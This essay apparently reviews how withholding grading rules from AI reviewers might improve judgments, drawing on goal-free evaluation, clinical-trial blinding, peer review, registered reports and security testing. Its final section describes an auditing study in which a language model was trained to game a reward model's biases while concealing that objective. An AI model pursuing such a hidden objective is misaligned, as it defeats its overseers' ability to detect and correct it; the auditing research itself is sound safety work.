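| Delayed grading rules | A verdict on the output | The rules |

The fingerprint comparison is the closest parallel to grading with a rubric. The output corresponds to the blurred print from the bag, and the rubric to the suspect's clear print. A reviewer who has just read the criterion "warns that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys" may read that warning into the answer's phrase "can interact", much as the FBI's examiners saw Mayfield's features in the print from Madrid. The graders that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often made this kind of mistake. Recording what the answer says before reading the criteria could help prevent it.

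Commit-first judging is a weaker parallel. Zhou's judge commits to an answer it is supposed to have reached independently of the candidate, but a reviewer who judges an output before learning the rules has already read that output. If the output is wrong but persuasive, the reviewer may record a mistaken approval.

### A three-step protocol for grading rules

Putting these ideas together gives the following procedure for a reviewer who will eventually see the rules:

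1. **Judge the output against the request.** In a new session, the reviewer receives the request and the output but not the grading rules, the score or the production history. It lists anything that makes the output unfit to use, quotes the passage where there is one, says how confident it is about each fault, and accepts or rejects the output.
2. **Record the verdict.** The system saves the list and the verdict where the reviewer can't alter them.
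3. **Disclose the rules and ask for an explanation of any change.** The reviewer can add faults freely. To withdraw one, it has to show from the request, the output or the rules why the objection was mistaken. The fact that no criterion covers a fault is not a sufficient reason.

The limits in the third step follow the suggestion that fingerprint examiners be allowed to add to their first analysis but not delete from it. Banning all withdrawals would be too strict here, because Jin and Chen found that reviewers without the rules sometimes invent requirements. A designer could also borrow the use of confidence, by asking a second reviewer to check any fault that the first reported as certain and then withdrew.

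In the first step, a reviewer with enough medical knowledge would reject the ibuprofen answer with the perfect score because its sentence about timing is false. The reviewer would then see from the rubric that the answer meets every criterion, but the sentence would still be false, so the objection would stand. The designer would also learn that the rubric has a gap.

The same reviewer might at first approve the answer that says only that the drugs "can interact", then learn that the rubric requires a kidney warning and change its verdict, citing that criterion. Likewise, a reviewer of the charging brief would learn in the third step which financial filing the brief had to cite.

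The evidence for the three steps is uneven. Researchers have tested the first step on its own. The rubric-free judges in the medical experiment and some of the reviewers in Song's study had the request but no grading rules. Those studies don't settle whether reviewers should see even the request at the start. Song's outside reviewers found slightly more planted errors without it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), taking the question away from a judge that had no source text raised its balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.790, although the researchers had predicted a fall. But a reviewer who has neither the request nor the rules can't tell whether an answer does what the user asked.

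The second step has only indirect support. Zhou and Gozel showed that committing to an answer can protect a judge that is able to do the task, but they did not test whether committing to a verdict on somebody else's work has a similar effect. Even without an experiment, saving the first verdict is useful because the designer keeps the reviewer's original opinion, whatever the reviewer decides after reading the rules.

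The third step is an inference, because none of these studies gave a reviewer the grading rules after a first verdict and measured what changed. The gunshot study suggests that late information can override a first judgment, so a reviewer may drop a real fault once it sees a perfect score on the rubric. Asking for an explanation exposes such a change but may not prevent it, since models can readily produce plausible reasons. A reviewer may instead defend its first verdict, just as models rated their own faulty patches too highly when they had written them earlier in the conversation.

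The experiment proposed in the previous section could measure both risks by adding a group of reviewers who receive the rubric only after recording a verdict. The researchers would count the real faults outside the rubric that these reviewers withdrew and the missing items that they added. They could then compare the final verdicts with those of reviewers who had the rubric from the start.

A designer could also adapt Gozel's advance test before using the protocol. The reviewer would receive the request, a few outputs with known faults that the rubric doesn't cover, and some sound outputs. It would not see the rubric. If it can't tell the faulty outputs from the sound ones, its first verdict will add little to what it can report once it has the rules.

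## Evaluators who are not told a program's goals

Under a three-step protocol, the reviewer still sees the rules in the end. In 1972 the philosopher Michael Scriven proposed a stricter method, goal-free evaluation, for people who evaluate schools, training courses and social services. The evaluator works without knowing the program's official goals, looks for whatever effects the program has had, and compares them with the needs of the people it affects.

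Youker (2024), in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation*, traces the idea to product testing. Consumers Union, the publisher of Consumer Reports, tests products against its own standards without asking manufacturers what they were trying to achieve. Scriven wanted to evaluate programs the same way, at a time when evaluation mostly meant checking whether a program had met its objectives. Youker, a former student of Scriven's, has written much of the later literature, so most accounts of the method come from someone who favours it.

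A program's goals resemble both a request and a set of grading rules, because they state what the staff should do and are the usual standard for judging success. A goal-free evaluator has neither, and so is closer to Song's artifact-only reviewers than to a rule-blind reviewer who has read the request.

### Scriven's reasons

Scriven thought that a list of goals narrows an evaluator's attention. The political scientist Evert Vedung later called such a list a "mental corset". An evaluator who knows that a tutoring scheme aims to raise reading scores will test reading, and may never ask what the pupils missed during tutoring. Youker and Ingraham (2014) recount in *Goal-Free Evaluation* that Scriven also doubted that goals save much work. An evaluator who cares about side effects must still choose among thousands of variables, and a list of three or ten goals barely shortens the search.

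He objected to the term "side effect". A patient with liver damage from a drug doesn't care whether the manufacturer intended it, and drug researchers look for harm all over the body. Social programs also have unintended effects. Youker (2019), in *What, How, and Why?*, gives the example of Alcoholics Anonymous, where a member may meet someone who helps them find a job or someone who becomes a new drinking companion.

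Scriven also wanted to protect evaluators' independence. Evaluators who don't know what the client hopes to hear can't easily slant their findings to please, and he compared keeping the goals from them to sequestering a jury. Official goals can also be vague, disputed or out of date, and outsiders sometimes don't know them. In 2005, anonymous donors promised to pay college tuition for graduates of the public high schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, without saying why. Some residents thought the donors cared about education, while others suspected a plan to revive the local economy. Because the donors didn't state their goals, any outside evaluation of the program is necessarily goal-free.

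### Would a goal that was met show up anyway?

An evaluator who is not told a program's goals may miss what the program was meant to achieve. Youker's *Goal-Free Evaluation In Theory & Practice* quotes Scriven's reply that if a program is achieving its goals, the achievements "should show up", and if they don't, they are irrelevant.

This is plausible for large, visible effects, but an evaluator can detect an effect only by measuring the right thing in the right people at the right time. A summer school might aim to stop pupils dropping out four years later, or a safety course might prepare staff for an emergency that happens once in ten years. Either program could succeed completely without a visiting evaluator seeing any effect, and its goal would still be relevant.

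In 11 of the 12 goal-free evaluations that Youker compared in 2019, the evaluators worked during or after the program and used no experimental design. An evaluator who decides afterwards that confidence or attendance matters may find that nobody recorded it at the start.

A wide search also produces more false discoveries. If a program has no effect and an evaluator tests 20 independent outcomes at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one apparent effect is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator who tests one goal named in advance runs a 5% risk. A goal-free evaluator can correct for the number of tests, but the correction makes real effects harder to detect.

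Scriven's claim also covers only goals that the program met. A missed goal may have no visible effects, so an evaluator who was never told about it may not report the failure. Reviewers without the study contract had the same difficulty with missing files. Scriven's version partly guards against this because its needs assessment can reveal an important need that the program left unmet, whether or not anybody had made it a goal. Vedung dropped the needs assessment to save time, and Youker also considers it unnecessary, but it is the part of the method most likely to expose an omission.

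### Running an evaluation without the goals

Youker and Ingraham say the evaluator must be independent of the program and its funders, and a screener must keep the program's goals from the evaluator. The screener can be an administrative assistant, an outsider or even the client, but can't help design the evaluation or collect its data. The screener holds the first meetings with the program, removes goals from documents and messages, and passes questions between the evaluator and the staff. A screener has to know the program fairly well to recognise a goal in, say, a staff handbook.

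The evaluator first finds out what the program does and whom it serves, through observation, interviews and screened documents. From this the evaluator chooses effects to examine, works out whether the program could have caused them, and judges whether they are good or bad. Beginners often become anxious because they don't know what data to collect. Ernest House, who may have been the first to try the method, wrote that evaluators don't appreciate the "warmth and security" of a list of goals until they work without one.

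### Two teams at a summer camp

Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016), in *Who Needs Goals?*, had a goal-free team and a goal-based team evaluate the same program. In the program, graduate students in occupational therapy gave a one-day course to more than 40 staff at a summer camp for people with disabilities. The staff learned how to help campers eat, dress and move, for example from a wheelchair to a bed.

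The evaluators were 13 social work students taking a course in program evaluation. The researchers randomly assigned them to the two teams. The course instructor trained and supervised both teams and hid the program's goals from one of them. Each student signed a promise not to discuss the work with the other team, and each team kept a log of anything that might compromise its approach.

| | Goal-based team | Goal-free team |
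|---|---|---|
| Students | 7 | 6 |
| Site visits | 4 | 3 |
| People in interviews and focus groups | 9 | 8 |
| Criteria | Safety; trainer competence; efficient organisation; comprehensiveness; retaining and applying knowledge | Understandable; educational; organised; approachable; flexible; applicable |
| Overall verdict | None, only a result for each criterion | Weighted total |

The two teams' criteria allow a small test of Scriven's claim. Both teams looked at how well the course was organised, what the staff learned and whether they could apply it. If the goal-based team drew its criteria from the program's goals, as instructed, then several of those goals also showed up in the goal-free team's criteria. But only the goal-based team listed safety as a criterion, although the course taught people to lift and feed campers. The goal-free team may have discussed safety under another heading.

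The goal-free team also gave the trainers credit for adapting when a problem came up on the day with a gait belt, which a carer holds to steady someone who is standing or walking. The trainers had not expected anyone to record this. One trainer thought the evaluators could include it because "they weren't so focused on the goals".

The 30 trainers then read both reports and rated each on 25 pairs of adjectives, such as useless–useful, from −3 to +3. The goal-free report averaged 2.00 and the goal-based one 1.91 (p = 0.07). The p-value means little, because the calculation treated about 750 ratings of each report as independent when they came from the same 30 people. The difference also depends on 19 ratings of −3, all for the goal-based report. Without them, its average would be 2.03, slightly above the goal-free report's. One or two readers who hated the report, or who read the scale backwards,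 could have given all 19.

A week later, 26 of the trainers discussed the reports. Fourteen preferred the goal-based one, often because they "knew what to look for" in it, and nine preferred the goal-free one. In an earlier account, also called *Who Needs Goals?*, Zielinski (2014) concludes that the trainers found neither report significantly more useful.

The study measured whether readers liked the reports, not whether the reports were right. Nobody checked which team had found more of the course's real faults. The readers were the people whose work the teams had judged, and the researchers did not ask the camp staff or the campers. Both teams also had the same instructor, report format and page limit, which may have made their reports more alike than those of independent professionals.

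Walsh (1980), in *An Empirical, Evaluative Comparison of the Goal-Based and Goal-Free Approaches*, found much larger differences. Walsh ran both kinds of evaluation at once on a short workshop for health care professionals and rated each against eight standards, including its purpose, evidence, analysis and reporting. The goal-based evaluation met the task's requirements better. The goal-free one took more time and needed a screener, but it was better at raising issues and suggesting new ways to look at the workshop. This fits the idea that withholding a standard widens the search but makes a set question harder to answer. However, the study covered only one workshop, and Walsh found several weaknesses in the comparison method.

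### Objections and replies

Critics of goal-free evaluation say that evaluators who lack the program's goals will use their own. The evaluation theorist Jane Davidson replied in 2005 that only incompetent evaluators do this. She argued that competent ones use values they can defend to others, and that the staff's preferences are not automatically better. This reply is good if the evaluator has established what people need, but weaker without a needs assessment, because the evaluator still has to decide which effects are good. At the camp, the goal-free team chose to reward trainers for being approachable and flexible, and another team might have chosen differently. Similarly, the rubric-free LLM judges' verdicts depended partly on how much weight they gave to brevity.

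Sponsors have a different complaint. Goal-free evaluation alone can't guarantee that they'll find out whether a program kept its promise. A foundation that pays for job training wants to know whether people found jobs, and it can't learn that from a report on improved friendships. Scriven suspected that managers dislike the method because they lose control over which outcomes the evaluator examines. A manager may want to steer an evaluation away from embarrassing results, but a funder also has a legitimate interest in the result it paid for.

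Goals are also hard to hide. A program's name or the tests its staff use may reveal its purpose. The goal-free team at the camp used two existing questionnaires on dressing, feeding and moving campers, and those topics revealed much of the course's purpose. The team looked at the results only after collecting all its data.

Some evaluators don't try to hide the goals. Of the 12 evaluations Youker compared, six used screening or blinding, and five were what he calls "goal-dismissive", meaning that the evaluators might learn the goals but did not ask about them or refer to them. He argues that this is closer to product testing, since Consumers Union takes no special steps to prevent its testers from learning what manufacturers intend. It is also more practical, but it relies on evaluators to disregard what they know, which the fingerprint examiners in Dror's experiment mostly failed to do.

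Goal-free evaluation cost more in Walsh's comparison. Scriven accepted that the method would sometimes have to find something important enough to justify its extra cost. Some evaluations reportedly have. One evaluation of a consortium for new farmers found a significant benefit that was not among the program's goals but justified continuing it. However, the evaluators themselves reported these successes, and the four evaluations that Youker and Ingraham (2013) reviewed in *An Assessment of Goal-Free Evaluation* were all small in scope and budget.

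### A supplement or a first phase

Scriven meant goal-free evaluation to supplement goal-based evaluation, and in 1974 he called it "only part of the total evaluation battery". Evaluators have generally used it that way. Eleven of the 12 evaluations in Youker's comparison supplemented goal-based work. A separate team can check at the same time whether the program met its goals, as at the camp, so that the sponsor learns this too.

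The same evaluator can do both goal-free and goal-based evaluation, provided the goal-free part comes first, because evaluators can't forget goals they already know. This is late disclosure, applied to a program's goals instead of grading rules. Scriven worked in this order when he evaluated an elementary school curriculum. House and a colleague did something similar with a biology course. They interviewed the staff at the end to compare the goals with their own observations before drafting the report.

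There is still little evidence that withholding a program's goals from evaluators improves evaluations. Scriven wrote in 1974 that a few experiments would be enough to show the method's worth. Forty years later, Youker and Ingraham could name only two studies, both doctoral dissertations, though they missed Walsh's study. According to Youker and colleagues, neither dissertation found a significant difference in how useful the reports were.

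Scriven went further in 1991, writing that every pure goal-free evaluation he knew of that followed a goal-based one had found substantial new side effects of the program. Even if he was right, a second team would probably find something new whatever its instructions, because it brings different people and more hours. To test whether withholding the goals made a difference, researchers would have to send a second goal-based team to some programs and a goal-free team to others, then compare how many important effects each added to the first report.

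## Blinding in clinical trials and peer review

Since about 1950, medical researchers have withheld information from the people who judge results, and they have compared judgments made with and without that information in hundreds of trials. Goal-free evaluation has far less evidence behind it. Journals and conferences similarly hide authors' names from peer reviewers. Both medical researchers and publishers call this blinding, and neither group hides the standard that people are supposed to apply.

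### What a blinded assessor knows

In a randomised clinical trial, chance determines whether each patient receives a new treatment or a comparison, such as a placebo or usual care. An outcome assessor then judges how each patient has fared. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) defines blinding as not knowing which treatment individual patients received. A blinded assessor still knows what to measure and how to score it. On the Hamilton depression scale, for example, blinded and unblinded assessors both rate a patient's symptoms against the same fixed list and add up the points.

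Recent practice fits this definition. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, and in 44 of them the assessors did not know which treatment patients had received. All 18 trials that relied on an assessor's ratings reported using blinded assessors.

A blinded assessor in a clinical trial is like a grader in an AI pipeline who has the whole rubric but doesn't know which of two models wrote an answer. Clinical trials are therefore better evidence for hiding a producer's identity than for hiding the grading rules. They also bear on whether to hide the grader's score from reviewers, because a reviewer who hears that an answer got full marks will expect it to be good, much as a doctor expects improvement in a patient who is taking a promising drug.

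### Two assessors for the same patients

The most direct way to measure the effect of blinding is to have blinded and unblinded assessors judge the same patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) found 21 trials that did this and had usable results, covering 4,391 patients. Each outcome had two possible values, such as healed or not healed, and most required a good deal of judgment.

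The researchers calculated each treatment's odds ratio twice, once from each kind of assessor. The odds of failure are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment succeeded. The odds ratio divides the odds in the group that got the new treatment by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the new treatment. They then compared the two results:

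ratio of odds ratios = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

The average was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. Assessors who knew which treatment patients had received exaggerated its benefit by 36% on average on this measure.

A few wrong judgments can produce such a bias. Suppose a trial of a new wound dressing has 100 patients in each group, and a blinded assessor finds 20 unhealed wounds in each. The odds ratio is 1, so the dressing has no effect. An unblinded assessor agrees on 194 of the 200 patients but counts six unhealed wounds under the new dressing as healed. The odds ratio becomes (14/86) ÷ (20/80), or 0.65, so the dressing appears to cut the odds of an unhealed wound by about a third. In the real trials, reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have removed the bias.

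The unblinded assessors were too optimistic about both groups, but more so about patients who had the new treatment. They recorded 35% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among these patients, and 18% fewer in the control groups. This difference distorts the comparison between treatments more than if the assessors had been equally optimistic about both groups.

Unblinded assessors do not always favour the new treatment. In one trial that compared a pill for an eye infection with an intravenous form of the same drug, they seem to have favoured the older intravenous form. Across the 21 trials the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using the average ratio to correct the results of any single trial.

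Even in these comparisons, blinded and unblinded assessments differed in more than what the assessor knew. In a trial of injections for facial folds, an unblinded clinician assessed patients in person, while three blinded evaluators assessed photographs. Every trial had at least one such possible confounder, although the results did not clearly depend on them. Most of the trials also tested surgery or another procedure, and the unblinded assessor may have performed it and so have a stake in its success.

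The same pattern appears with other kinds of measurement. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports that unblinded assessors exaggerated benefits by 0.23 standard deviations on subjective rating scales. For outcomes measured as the time until an event, the corresponding ratio was 0.73.

### A larger study with no clear effect

In the MetaBLIND study, Moustgaard, Hróbjartsson and colleagues instead compared blinded and unblinded trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials of one medical question, and then averaged the differences across meta-analyses. They used 142 meta-analyses that contained both kinds of trial, with 1,153 trials in all. For assessors' judgments of subjective outcomes, they had 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials.

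| Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Hróbjartsson and colleagues: same patients | Moustgaard and colleagues: different trials |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes in the analysis | 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| Highly subjective outcomes | 0.55 (0.32 to 0.95) | 1.10 (0.75 to 1.63) |
| Moderately subjective outcomes | 0.93 (0.56 to 1.54) | 1.05 (0.83 to 1.38) |

MetaBLIND found no average effect of blinding assessors, patients or healthcare providers. The effect also did not grow with the amount of judgment an outcome required, although the theory predicts that it would. The researchers had not expected this, and they offer several explanations besides the possibility that blinding matters less than most people think.

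Trials with blinded assessors also differ from unblinded trials in other ways. An unblinded trial may be "pragmatic", meaning it admits a wide range of patients and does little to make sure they take the treatment. Such trials tend to find a smaller benefit. If unblinded assessors then exaggerate that benefit, the two effects can cancel out.

The choice of meta-analyses may also hide an effect of blinding. Where researchers consider blinding essential, they may blind every trial, which leaves no unblinded trials for comparison. Meta-analysts may be more willing to pool blinded and unblinded trials when the results look similar.

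Moustgaard and colleagues may have put some trials in the wrong group. They usually counted everyone in a placebo-controlled drug trial as blinded if its authors called it "double blind", a term that researchers use loosely. They wanted to repeat the analysis using only trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few. But misclassification alone probably doesn't explain the result. If the true ratio were 0.64, about a third of the trials in each group would have to be misclassified to bring the average up to 0.86, the lower end of MetaBLIND's interval.

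The comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment can bias an assessor, because blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same patients. But they are weaker evidence about the typical trial, since few trials use both kinds of assessor, and researchers may have used both where they suspected a problem. Later reviews weigh the two kinds of evidence differently. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, are highly certain that unblinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. *The impact of blinding on trial results* gives the comparisons within trials moderate certainty and those between trials low certainty. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found no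 effect of assessor blinding on reports of harm (a ratio of 1.00), but this was a comparison between trials.

Moustgaard and colleagues still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible. The same advice seems sensible for AI reviewers, since removing a model's name or an earlier score from a prompt takes almost no effort. A designer can test how much such information matters by having reviewers judge the same outputs with and without it. Comparing two pipelines that happen to differ in this respect would be less informative because, as in MetaBLIND, other differences could affect the result.

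### Hiding the authors' names

Peer reviewers advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper. In single-blind review they know who wrote it, and in double-blind review they don't. Reviewers in both systems know what the journal or conference is looking for, so blinding here also hides identity but not the standards.

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) tested the effect of hiding authors' identities from reviewers at WSDM 2017, a computer science conference. Four committee members reviewed each paper, and only two of them could see the authors' names and affiliations. Reviewers who had this information were more likely to recommend accepting papers by famous authors, with odds 1.63 times as high as those of the other reviewers. The odds ratio was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. For a paper that would otherwise have a 25% chance of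 a favourable recommendation, a famous author would raise the chance to about 35%, and a top company to about 41%.

Both kinds of reviewer read the same papers, so better work by famous authors can't explain the gap. But the committee may have known it was part of a test. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* notes that the call for papers announced the mixture of review types, and that the researchers did not say what they had told the reviewers.

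An experiment with a single paper produced a larger effect. As *Pandora's Box* recounts, a group at the University of Innsbruck invited 3,300 researchers to review an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate with about 54,000 citations, and Sabiou Inoua, a former student of his with 42 citations. Each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua, or neither. Researchers were more likely to agree to review the paper when the invitation named Smith (38.5%) than when it named nobody (30.7%) or Inoua (28.5%).

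People who accept an invitation because of a famous name may also be kinder reviewers. To separate the two effects, Huber and colleagues (2022) took the researchers who had agreed to review the paper without seeing an author's name and randomly gave them one of its three versions. They report that 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting the paper when it carried Smith's name, 48% when it carried no name and 65% when it carried Inoua's.

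Other studies had similar results, though some were weaker. *The present and future of peer review* describes a medical conference where single-blind review favoured abstracts from prestigious American institutions and from English-speaking countries. In one experiment in the review of geographic bias, participants rated the strength of the evidence in research abstracts from 0 to 100. Abstracts from rich countries scored only 1.35 points higher than those from poor ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

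None of these experiments shows which verdict was right. A well-known author's record is some evidence of how carefully they work, and *The Peer Review Process* points out that a reviewer who knows the author can check a paper's claims against that author's earlier publications. But 65% and 23% are very different rejection rates for the same text, and a reviewer who has the text should need the author's reputation less than someone who has only the title. The medical study described at the start suggests that a name may also matter less when the reviewer is a model.

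### Reviewing the plan before the results exist

Some journals hide a study's results from reviewers by having them review the study before the authors collect data. In this format, called a registered report, the authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses, and reviewers can ask for changes. If the reviewers and editor approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the study whatever it finds, provided that the authors carry out the plan properly. Once the data are in, reviewers check the finished paper against the approved plan.

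These reviewers know more about the rules than ordinary reviewers do, because they have the full plan and approved it before any exciting result could sway them. Hróbjartsson and colleagues took a similar precaution on a small scale by having team members rate each trial's methods from a copy with the comparison between blinded and unblinded assessors blanked out.

*Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) traces the idea to the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, where Martin Johnson introduced a version in the mid-1970s. Parapsychology is a revealing place to try it because, if psychic powers don't exist, positive results must come from chance or error. Wiseman and colleagues compared 17 years of registered and unregistered papers from the journal and found what they call circumstantial evidence that registration reduced questionable research practices.

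According to *Preregistration in practice*, Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of modern registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Two other comparisons found smaller gaps, 64% versus 79% and 48% versus 66%. These grouped registered reports with preregistered studies, whose authors record a plan in advance but don't necessarily have it reviewed.

Publication bias, the tendency of positive results to reach print more often than negative ones, explains some of the difference but would have to be extreme to explain all of it. If 44% of all psychology studies had positive results and journals published all of them, they could publish only about 3% of the negative studies for 96% of published studies to be positive. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a much milder bias in antidepressant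 trials, where 98% of positive trials and 48% of negative ones appeared in print. Those rates would raise a true share of 44% to only about 62%.

Registering a plan probably also reduces positive results by making it harder for authors to try several analyses and report the one that worked, or to adjust the hypothesis to suit the data. Authors may also choose the format for different kinds of studies, such as attempts to repeat a doubtful finding, which would produce fewer positive results under any system of review. No one randomly assigned studies to the two formats in these comparisons, so they can't separate the explanations.

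The available evidence suggests that the low share of positive results in registered reports is not a sign of worse studies. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for the rigour of their methods and analysis, and about the same for novelty and creativity. The ordinary papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria. The researchers may have recognised which papers were registered reports, which could have influenced their ratings.

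A designer could borrow this arrangement by having someone review a rubric before the producer has written anything. Without a fluent, high-scoring answer in front of them, the reviewer might notice sooner that the rubric has few penalties. RubricBench partly did this by having its annotators write their criteria without seeing the answers. But a reviewer at that stage can't foresee every mistake, such as the ibuprofen answer's false sentence about timing, so someone still has to read the finished answer.

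### Outcomes that change between plan and paper

Clinical trials also provide the strongest case for showing reviewers the rules. Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to declare in a detailed protocol and a public registry which outcomes they will measure and when. The primary outcome is the main one used to judge the trial, and the rest are secondary. If researchers later drop a disappointing outcome and report a better one without saying so, the published paper can still look complete. Two trials with different plans could produce the same paper, so a reviewer has to compare the paper with the plan to detect the change.

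Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked outcome reporting in every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They used CONSORT, a set of trial-reporting guidelines that lists all five journals as endorsers. CONSORT allows researchers to change outcomes after a trial begins if they declare and explain the change, so the team counted declared changes as correct reporting.

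Of the 67 trials, 58 had at least one undeclared discrepancy. The papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes that researchers had declared in advance, but only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, an average of 5.4 per trial.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Undeclared new outcomes per trial | Correction letters sent | Letters published |
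|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 6.4 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 4.1 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 8.0 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 2.9 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 5.4 | 58 | 23 |

The percentages for the *BMJ* and *Annals* are based on only a few trials. Goldacre and colleagues also counted every discrepancy equally and did not try to show that any had changed a trial's conclusion. There is some reason for concern about this, because in an earlier review cited in the COMPare paper, changes to outcomes favoured statistically significant results in half the trials where researchers could check.

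The team sent each journal a letter for every misreported trial it had published. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, though it formally corrected one of the trials. *The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to print the letters it accepted. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter they received.

Editors at *Annals* disputed the importance of the original plan. They wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship", and that COMPare seemed to assume researchers could design a trial perfectly at the outset. They had a point. Plans, like rubrics, can have gaps, and researchers may learn during a trial that they chose a poor measure, but CONSORT already allows for this.

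Two journals said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their papers included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* also said that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol that predated the trial, so the team relied on registry entries for the others. One trial had three different sets of planned outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol, so even a diligent reader could not have known which set applied.

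A reviewer who has the plan can still misread it. In a trial of a hepatitis C drug, the researchers had promised to report how many patients had no detectable virus four weeks after treatment ended. The published paper instead gave the figure for the fourth week of treatment. When COMPare pointed this out, the *New England Journal*'s editors replied that the two were equivalent. The COMPare team also made mistakes, with two known errors among 756 discrepancies. It added two outcomes to its own study after the start, and declared them.

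### Reviewers who don't open the plan

Many peer reviewers do not compare a trial manuscript with its registry entry. For *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013) surveyed clinical trial authors, as well as reviewers for three medical journals. Of the 676 respondents who had reviewed a trial in the previous two years, 232 (34%) had looked at its registry entry. The true share is probably lower, because only 37.5% of those invited took part and the journals' reviewers were likely to know more about registration than most.

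Of the reviewers who checked the registry, about 89% said they mentioned any discrepancies they found in their comments, and 20% advised the editor not to accept the paper. Those who had not checked most often said that the manuscript had no registration number (34%) or that they had no time (33%). About a quarter thought the registry was not useful for peer review, and thirteen assumed that the journal had already checked.

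Respondents also disagreed about who should compare the manuscript with the registry, with 31% choosing the academic editor, 26% the managing editor and 25% the peer reviewer. If no one is assigned the job, editors and reviewers may each reasonably expect someone else to do it.

The survey suggests sending reviewers the registered information with the manuscript. Among respondents who thought reviewers should do the checking, 63% expected a direct link to the registry entry to be effective. But *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* describes a trial at medical journals that sent reviewers information about the registration and did not find that this reduced discrepancies. Reviewers may have ignored the information, or authors and editors may have ignored the reviewers.

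Another approach is to add a reviewer whose only job is to look for undisclosed differences between the registration and the manuscript. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tested this on 21 manuscripts at two journals. Authors addressed most of the extra reviewers' comments, and neither authors nor editors objected to running a full trial. This was a feasibility study with no comparison group, so it can't show that fewer discrepancies reached print. A full trial would need to randomly assign manuscripts to receive the extra reviewer or not, then count the undisclosed changes left in the published papers.

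## What red teams and auditors are told

Clients decide before each test what to tell computer security testers, whereas a peer reviewer can usually look up a trial's registered plan. Security testing therefore has established terms for how much a tester knows, and researchers who audit AI models have borrowed them.

### No, partial and full knowledge

In a penetration test, specialists try to break into an organisation's systems with its permission. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *black box testing* as assuming no knowledge of a system's internal structure, and *White Box Testing* as assuming explicit and substantial knowledge of it. Salesforce's training page *Get to Know Penetration Testing* describes a grey-box test between the two, where testers might have architectural diagrams or login credentials.

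A black-box tester can't see the inside of a program but still needs to know what the program is supposed to do. This is similar to the position of a reviewer who has the rules but not the production history.

A security tester without inside knowledge simulates an outside attacker. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* also describes internal tests, which show how much damage a malicious employee or an intruder already inside the system could do. When the same people run both tests, the guide recommends running the external one first, because inside information would give them an advantage that an outside attacker lacks and "reduce the validity of the test".

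Scriven used the same order for revealing a program's goals, but for a different reason. He feared that evaluators who knew the goals would overlook things, whereas NIST is concerned that testers with inside information would find more than an outsider would.

A client can also hide a test from its own IT staff, with senior management's knowledge. The guide calls this a covert test. It gives a better picture of everyday security because the staff aren't on alert. But it costs more and misses many vulnerabilities, partly because the testers usually exploit the most basic weaknesses that let them in.

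Official guidance favours giving testers knowledge of the system when the aim is to find as many faults as possible. NIST's catalogue of security controls, quoted in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, describes a standard method that begins with an analysis "based on full knowledge of the system". Salesforce's page gives the usual practical reason, that testers with the documents needn't spend time on reconnaissance. If testers would otherwise spend four days of a ten-day test mapping the network, the documents give them ten days to look for faults instead of six. They should therefore find more faults per hour, but none of this guidance gives measurements.

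### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested AI auditors with a similar exercise. One team trained a language model to pursue an objective without revealing it. The objective was to game a reward model, a model that scores outputs during training, by exploiting its known biases. Other teams investigated the language model without knowing the objective. These auditors were rule-blind, since nobody had told them what the scoring rewarded or where it went wrong.

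Marks and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) recount in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the fourth had access only through an API. It could send the model prompts and read its replies, but it could not inspect the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, or search the training data for signs of what the model had learned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, attributes the other teams' success largely to samples of that data.

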